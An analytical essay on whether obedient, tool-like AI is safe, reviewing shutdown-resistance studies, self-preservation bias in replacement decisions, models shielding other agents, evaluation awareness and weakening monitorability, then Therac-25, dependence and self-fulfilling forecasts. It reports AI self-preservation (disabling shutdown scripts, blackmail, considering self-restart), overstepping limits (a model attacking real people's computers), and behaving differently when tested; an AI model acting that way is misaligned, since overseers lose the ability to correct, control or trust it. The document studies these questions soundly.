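DeepSeek's August model disabled a shutdown program in 40% of the relevant runs without guardrails and in 12% with them, according to Faisal's *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (2026). DeepSeek publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), so anyone can download them and run the model without the guardrails. These are the most recent published rates, and they come from Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, commissioned the assessment, but agreed the fee in advance and had no power to change the findings. In October, a Chinese safety group had also found that DeepSeek's latest model could disable shutdown software, though the model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions (AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent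 tests* (2026)).

According to Faisal, the program in Concordia's test would have switched the model off once the model had finished its task. If so, the result is hard to reconcile with DeepMind's finding that models comply when they have nothing left to do. The model may have acted before it had finished, or may not have treated the task as finished. The public summary does not include the prompts or the number of cases, so outsiders cannot tell whether unclear instructions contributed to the behaviour. Concordia AI cautions against treating the behaviour as a sign of intent.

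In December 2025, Palisade moved its tests from simulated computers to a robot. The robot's instructions allowed for a shutdown, but it still showed some resistance (*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026)).

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) looked for inconsistent judgements instead of using shutdown programs. Suppose a company's current AI system scores 80% on a set of tests and a possible replacement scores 81.5%. The researchers told a model that it was the current system and asked whether the company should switch. They then told it that it was the replacement and asked again with the same scores. A model that rejects the switch both times may just think that a gain of 1.5 points is too small to justify switching, but one that rejects it only when told it is the current system has changed its answer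 because of its role.

The researchers put 1,000 such scenarios to 23 models, and 13 of the models showed this self-favouring pattern more than 40% of the time. The rate was 77.7% for a fast version of Grok 4, 61.3% for GPT-5.2 and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model answering at random would show the pattern 25% of the time, but it would also argue against itself in both roles equally often, and the researchers found this extremely rare.

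The bias was strongest when the replacement was less than two points better. Models playing the current system often cited switching costs that the scenario had not mentioned, then dismissed such costs when they played the replacement. Models showed less bias when they reasoned more. One version of Qwen3, a Chinese open model, showed it 85.6% of the time without written reasoning and 41.6% with it. Models also favoured themselves less when the researchers described the replacement as a continuation of the same system, which recalls Yudkowsky's remark in 2001 that a goal is equally safe with any other entity that shares it.

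Migliarini and colleagues call this self-preservation, but a model may be treating "you are the current system" as an instruction to argue for that side, as a lawyer would for any client. The model's answer also has no consequences for the model. The results still matter to a company that asks an AI system whether to replace it, something a calculator can't advise on.

Dawn Song and colleagues at the University of California found that some models would also interfere with the shutdown of another AI system, and did so more when they had worked with it before. Song told Fortune that the prompts did not stress any task or goal, so DeepMind's objection to earlier tests does not apply. In a study by researchers in Stuttgart and Oxford, agents assigned to supervise another system and switch it off if necessary tried to prevent the shutdown in 38.3% of cases. One agent compared switching the other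 system off to killing (AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026), citing the German newspaper Bild).

A wish to survive or to finish its own task doesn't explain well why a model would protect another system, since doing so doesn't keep the model itself running. Fortune reports that the California researchers suggested the models might be following human patterns of protecting others, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. Developers usually want models to avoid harm. If a model also tries to avoid harm to other AI systems, it may resist shutdowns because of a value its developers tried to give it, a possibility that the calculator analogy leaves out.

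### Are the models imitating stories?

Anthropic blames Claude's blackmail partly on fiction about hostile AI, and pretraining experiments by Tice and colleagues showed that text about AI can change what a model chooses. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) tests this more directly for shutdown. The researchers trained models on short exchanges in which an AI treats its continued operation as worth preserving. In one, a person asks the AI whether it is alive, and it answers that it isn't in the biological sense, then says that shutting it down would mean losing unfinished work and what it has learned about its user.

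Another AI then talked with the trained models in 36 new scenarios, for up to eight turns each, and a third AI scored how self-preserving the models were on a scale from 1 to 10. The models applied what they had learned in training to the new scenarios. In one conversation that scored 8, the model argued clearly for its own preservation but neither refused to shut down nor deceived anyone.

So training on text alone can teach a model to argue for its survival. But these researchers chose the text for that purpose, and arguing against a shutdown is much milder than preventing one.

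Imitation seems a good explanation for the blackmail, which took place in a scenario plotted like a thriller. It fits the arithmetic test less well. A model copying HAL should resist most when told that a newer model will replace it, but in DeepMind's version of the test all three models complied. In the cases where Gemini resisted, it wrote about finishing its problems. The evidence from that test favours the explanation that the models were pursuing the task, and that unclear instructions determined whether they put the task or the shutdown first.

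The cause matters because developers can rewrite unclear instructions and may be able to counteract bad stories, but they cannot simply train a model to stop pursuing its task, because they want it to do that.

### Models that suspect a test

Shutdown experiments also depend on models taking them seriously, and many models suspect they are being tested. In DeepMind's original version, Gemini did not comply in some runs, and in 33% of those it wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. When the researchers had told it in advance to allow a shutdown, it failed to comply in fewer runs, but it wondered about this in 89% of them. A model that has learned to look for what its grader wants might well treat the message as a puzzle.

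Suspicion of being tested can also make a model behave better. In Anthropic's blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the supervisor in about 55% of runs where it stated that the scenario was real, but in about 7% of runs where it stated that it was in a test. A laboratory test could therefore overstate or understate how often a model would resist shutdown in real use. The comparison isn't conclusive, because whatever led Claude to call some runs real may also have affected its behaviour in other ways.

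Without guardrails, DeepSeek's model showed signs of suspecting a test in 80% of runs and resisted shutdown in 40%. If both figures cover the same runs, it showed those signs in at least half of the runs in which it resisted. In those runs, either it thought resisting was the right answer or the suspicion made no difference.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before their release, reported in December 2026 that the problem was getting worse (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In 96% of runs of one of its tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. At that rate, the model would fail to raise the possibility in only 40 of 1,000 runs. Even if it never resisted shutdown in those 40, its true rate of resistance when it doesn't suspect a test could be as high as 7%.

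Researchers can still examine a model's written reasoning, as DeepMind did with Gemini, but this is becoming less reliable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Without writing down any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for earlier models. A model could work out how a shutdown would affect its task with much less thought than such a 40-minute problem requires, so its reasons for resisting might never appear in writing.

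Anthropic also looks inside the network for signs that a model has recognised a test. In 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, such recognition seemed to affect a choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether this recognition makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

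*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model reasons that nothing is real. In July 2026 Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model, tried to attack the computers of real people who had nothing to do with the security test it was taking. The researchers recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. By the paper's standard, the shutdown experiments count against the comparison with calculators, although their percentages do not predict how often models would resist shutdown in real use.

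One well-described case also comes from ordinary work. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an internal model working as a research assistant had read on Slack, an office messaging service, that a system update would shut it down. IT之家's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026) reports that the model considered arranging its own restart but dropped the idea. It saved notes for a handover, warned the researcher about the interruption and asked for a missing access key. When it had the key, it moved its work to the new system by itself.

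Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, did not count this as misalignment, but warned that a model preparing for shutdowns could make other incidents more serious. The model did not resist, since it told the researcher about the problem and waited for the key. But it noticed a shutdown that nobody had told it about, compared ways of dealing with it and chose one that kept its work going. A calculator cannot do any of this, so the fact that calculators never resist gives us little reason to expect that such a model will always choose as well as it did here.

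## Can a machine that never resists still do serious harm?

The last step of the calculator analogy infers that a machine is safe because it will not resist. Even if every AI system stopped as soon as somebody told it to, that inference would still need support, because some machines that never resist have killed people.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a cancer radiation machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987 (Leveson and Turner, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, 1993). Three died from the effects, though one of them already had terminal cancer.

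The machine treated shallow tissue with a beam of electrons and deeper tissue with X-rays, which required a beam about 100 times stronger. A turntable moved the right equipment into place to spread or weaken the beam. If the turntable was in the wrong position, a dangerously concentrated beam could reach the patient. An older model, the Therac-20, had separate circuits and mechanical locks to prevent this. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

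In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, and quickly corrected it. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, and it did not register the correction she made during that time. The turntable moved to the position for electrons, but the beam kept its X-ray settings. The patient should have received a radiation dose of 180 rads. Later simulations suggested that he received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in less than a second, and he died five months later.

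The machine shut itself down immediately afterwards. Its display read "Malfunction 54" and showed a dose far below the prescribed one, because the beam had overwhelmed the sensors. So the operator pressed "P" for "proceed", and the beam came on again. In an earlier accident in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine shut down five times, and the operator restarted it after each of the first four.

Staff could have switched the machine off at any time, but they had little reason to think they should. Operators saw error messages constantly, up to about 40 a day at one clinic, and the Tyler operator had learned in training that an overdose was virtually impossible. AECL believed this too. It sent a hospital in Yakima, Washington, two pages of technical reasons why the machine could not have burned a patient there. AECL blamed the Hamilton accident on a faulty switch, although it could not reproduce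 the fault, and claimed its repair had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer.

The Tyler clinic spent more than two weeks looking for an electrical fault, found none and began using the machine again on 7 April. Four days later the machine gave another patient a fatal overdose. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, then worked with the operator until they could reproduce the error, which they found depended on how fast she typed.

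People may have the power to stop a machine without knowing when to use it. The overdose in Tyler took less than a second, so nobody could have reacted in time. But ten months had passed since the first accident, and people could have withdrawn the machine in that time if they had understood what was happening. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory could likewise have stopped his machines, but he didn't know in time that he should.

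### When the user wants to do harm

An obedient tool can be as dangerous as its user's aims and its own abilities allow. In *Why The Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, argued that new technologies would put mass destruction within reach of individuals and small groups. Building a nuclear weapon had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but Joy thought knowledge alone would be enough to cause mass destruction with genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics.

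In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations. A few of the attempts succeeded. The attackers divided the work into tasks that looked harmless and told the model that it was helping a legitimate security company. The attack did not require Claude to have any goal of its own. The attackers could have stopped Claude at any time, but they wanted it to continue. Anthropic could also stop it by closing their accounts, which it did, but only after noticing the attack. A developer that lets anyone download its model cannot stop attackers this way.

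A calculator does the same arithmetic for a poisoner as for a nurse, but it gives the poisoner very little help. A tool becomes more dangerous as it can do more and as more people have it. If one person in ten million would use a tool to kill large numbers of people, a tool with a billion users would have about 100 such users.

### Machines that people cannot afford to switch off

Joy's essay also quotes a passage about dependence by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. Joy found it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who doesn't name Kaczynski as the author until the next page. Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people and seriously injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called these actions murderous and criminally insane, but saw some merit in the passage's reasoning.

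Kaczynski imagined machines that could do everything better than people. He expected people to let the machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, until the decisions became too complex for people to make. By then, he wrote of the machines, "turning them off would amount to suicide". He did not expect people to hand over power deliberately, or machines to seize it.

Suppose a delivery company discovers that its routing software has a fault that loses 15% of parcels and will take a month to repair. In the software's first year, experienced dispatchers could take over and lose only 10%, so the company should switch the software off. Ten years later, those dispatchers have retired and their replacements would lose 80%, so the company will keep running software it knows is faulty. The off switch works as well as it did in the first year, but using it would now cause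 far more parcels to be lost.

The Therac-25 shows a mild form of this. In February 1987, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared the machine defective and asked AECL to recommend that hospitals stop using it for routine treatment. But the FDA allowed its use, with extreme caution, where a patient's need outweighed the risk. Leveson and Turner acknowledge that there is no simple way to decide when to forbid a device that also saves lives.

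Kaczynski's passage offers no evidence that people would become as dependent as he feared. The delivery company could avoid the problem by continuing to train dispatchers, just as hospitals keep generators in case the power grid fails. But it would have to pay for people who seem unnecessary in most years, while its competitors might not.

### Predictions that cause what they predict

Even a system that only makes predictions can do harm, because a forecast can change events, as in the example of Scientist AI and the drug trial. According to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 and illustrated it with an invented run on a bank. If enough customers believe that a sound bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Machine-learning researchers study such effects as *performative prediction*, a term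 from a 2020 paper by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change the outcome and so make itself wrong. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains how three economists and social scientists answered him in 1954: as long as the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast, at least one forecast will match the outcome it causes. But there may be several such forecasts, and some may be much worse for people than others.

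Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. If the newspaper publishes a probability *p*, the actual chance of a run becomes

*p* − 1.5 × (*p* − 0.1) × (*p* − 0.6) × (*p* − 0.9).

When *p* is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, one of the brackets is zero, so the forecast is exactly right. The table also shows each forecast's *quadratic score*, a standard way of rewarding accuracy. The score is twice the probability the forecast gave to what happened, minus the sum of the squares of its probabilities for a run and for no run. For example, a forecast of 10% scores 0.98 if there is no run and −0.62 if there is one. With a 10% chance of a run, it averages 0.82.

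| Published forecast of a run | Actual chance of a run | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 30% | 24.6% | 0.62 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.89 |

Forecasts of a 10% and a 90% chance of a bank run are equally accurate, but the bank will probably survive the first and probably not the second. A system that accounted for its own influence and maximized its score would announce that a run was certain, which is the worst forecast for the bank and not quite true. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every scoring rule of this kind, which rewards honesty when forecasts don't affect the outcome, can reward a false forecast when they do.

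A system that chooses forecasts for their effects is an agent, so a defender of tools could reasonably exclude it. But a predictor can also cause bank runs without choosing forecasts that way. Suppose its developers repeatedly retrain it to match how often runs followed its last forecast. If it first forecasts a 50% chance of a run, runs follow 47.6% of the time, and retraining gradually lowers the forecast to about 10%, so most of the banks survive. If it starts at 70%, runs follow 71.8% of the time, and the forecast climbs to about 90%, so most of them don't survive.

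This predictor has no goal and would be easy to switch off, but its forecasts keep coming true, so its record gives nobody a reason to do so. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected there never show a need to change the model.

One of several proposed remedies, described in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017), is to train an oracle to predict what would happen if nobody saw its forecast, as Scientist AI would. The oracle's answers are sometimes hidden from everyone, and it earns rewards only for those. Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this on invented companies whose profits rose with the forecast. One company would have earned 6 if nobody saw a forecast, so the oracle learned to predict 6. When investors saw that prediction, the company earned 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true if investors had seen it,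 but the oracle had no incentive to find it.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes rewarding each of two predictors only for being more accurate than the other. Neither would gain by making events easier to predict, since that would help its rival just as much. But this proposal only addresses the predictors' incentives, and people could still panic over an honest forecast.

### Testing, law and competent operators

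People who favour tool-like AI can reply that these are familiar problems. Faulty machines, criminals, dependence and financial panics existed long before AI, and societies have dealt with them through testing, law and competent operators. None involves a machine that resists correction, so people stay in charge and can learn from their mistakes. *AI as Normal Technology* takes a similar view of AI as a whole.

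The Therac-25's history supports much of this. The Therac-20 had the same software error, triggered by typing, but its separate safety circuits kept the beam off. When new students at the University of Chicago made unusual typing mistakes, the error blew the machine's fuses and nobody was hurt. After the accidents, under pressure from the FDA and hospitals, AECL added a circuit to the Therac-25 that cut off the beam after a single dangerous pulse, whatever the software did.

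*The Therac-25: 30 Years Later* (Leveson, 2017) gives an even better example of success. The US Navy used to lose an average of one submarine every three years. After losing the *Thresher* in 1963, it started a strict safety programme and lost none of the submarines in the programme over the next 54 years.

But Leveson also reports that radiation overdoses have continued, and argues that it is unrealistic to rely on operators to catch a machine's errors. Testing can miss them too. The last Therac-25 accident, in Yakima in 1987, had a different cause from those in Tyler. The software skipped a check of the turntable whenever a counter read zero, which happened on every 256th pass through part of the program. The error did harm only if an operator gave a command at that moment, so it could go unnoticed for years.

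No operator could have reacted in time to stop the Tyler overdose, but engineers can build a circuit that cuts off a beam in a fraction of a second. This works because they know that too much radiation is dangerous and can measure it. They have no comparable way to measure the danger of a forecast that might start a panic, or of a plan that nobody can check.

Scale can make a rare fault much more serious. Hospitals had only 11 Therac-25s, but people around the world could use the same AI adviser. Suppose it gives dangerously wrong advice once in a million uses. A hospital that consulted it 100 times a day would see one case every 27 years on average, and might never suspect a fault. With 100 million uses a day worldwide, there would be 100 cases every day. So many cases could also make the fault easier to find, but only if somebody collected them. The hospitals with Therac-25s did not know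 about one another's early accidents. A US government study in the 1980s found that the FDA heard about fewer than 1% of deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals.

Keeping people in charge also helps only if those people want to prevent harm. In the passage that Joy quotes, Kaczynski expects that if people keep control of the machines, a tiny elite will control the large systems and no longer need anyone else's work. Rulers today depend on soldiers and officials who sometimes refuse orders, and machines that always obeyed would remove that check.
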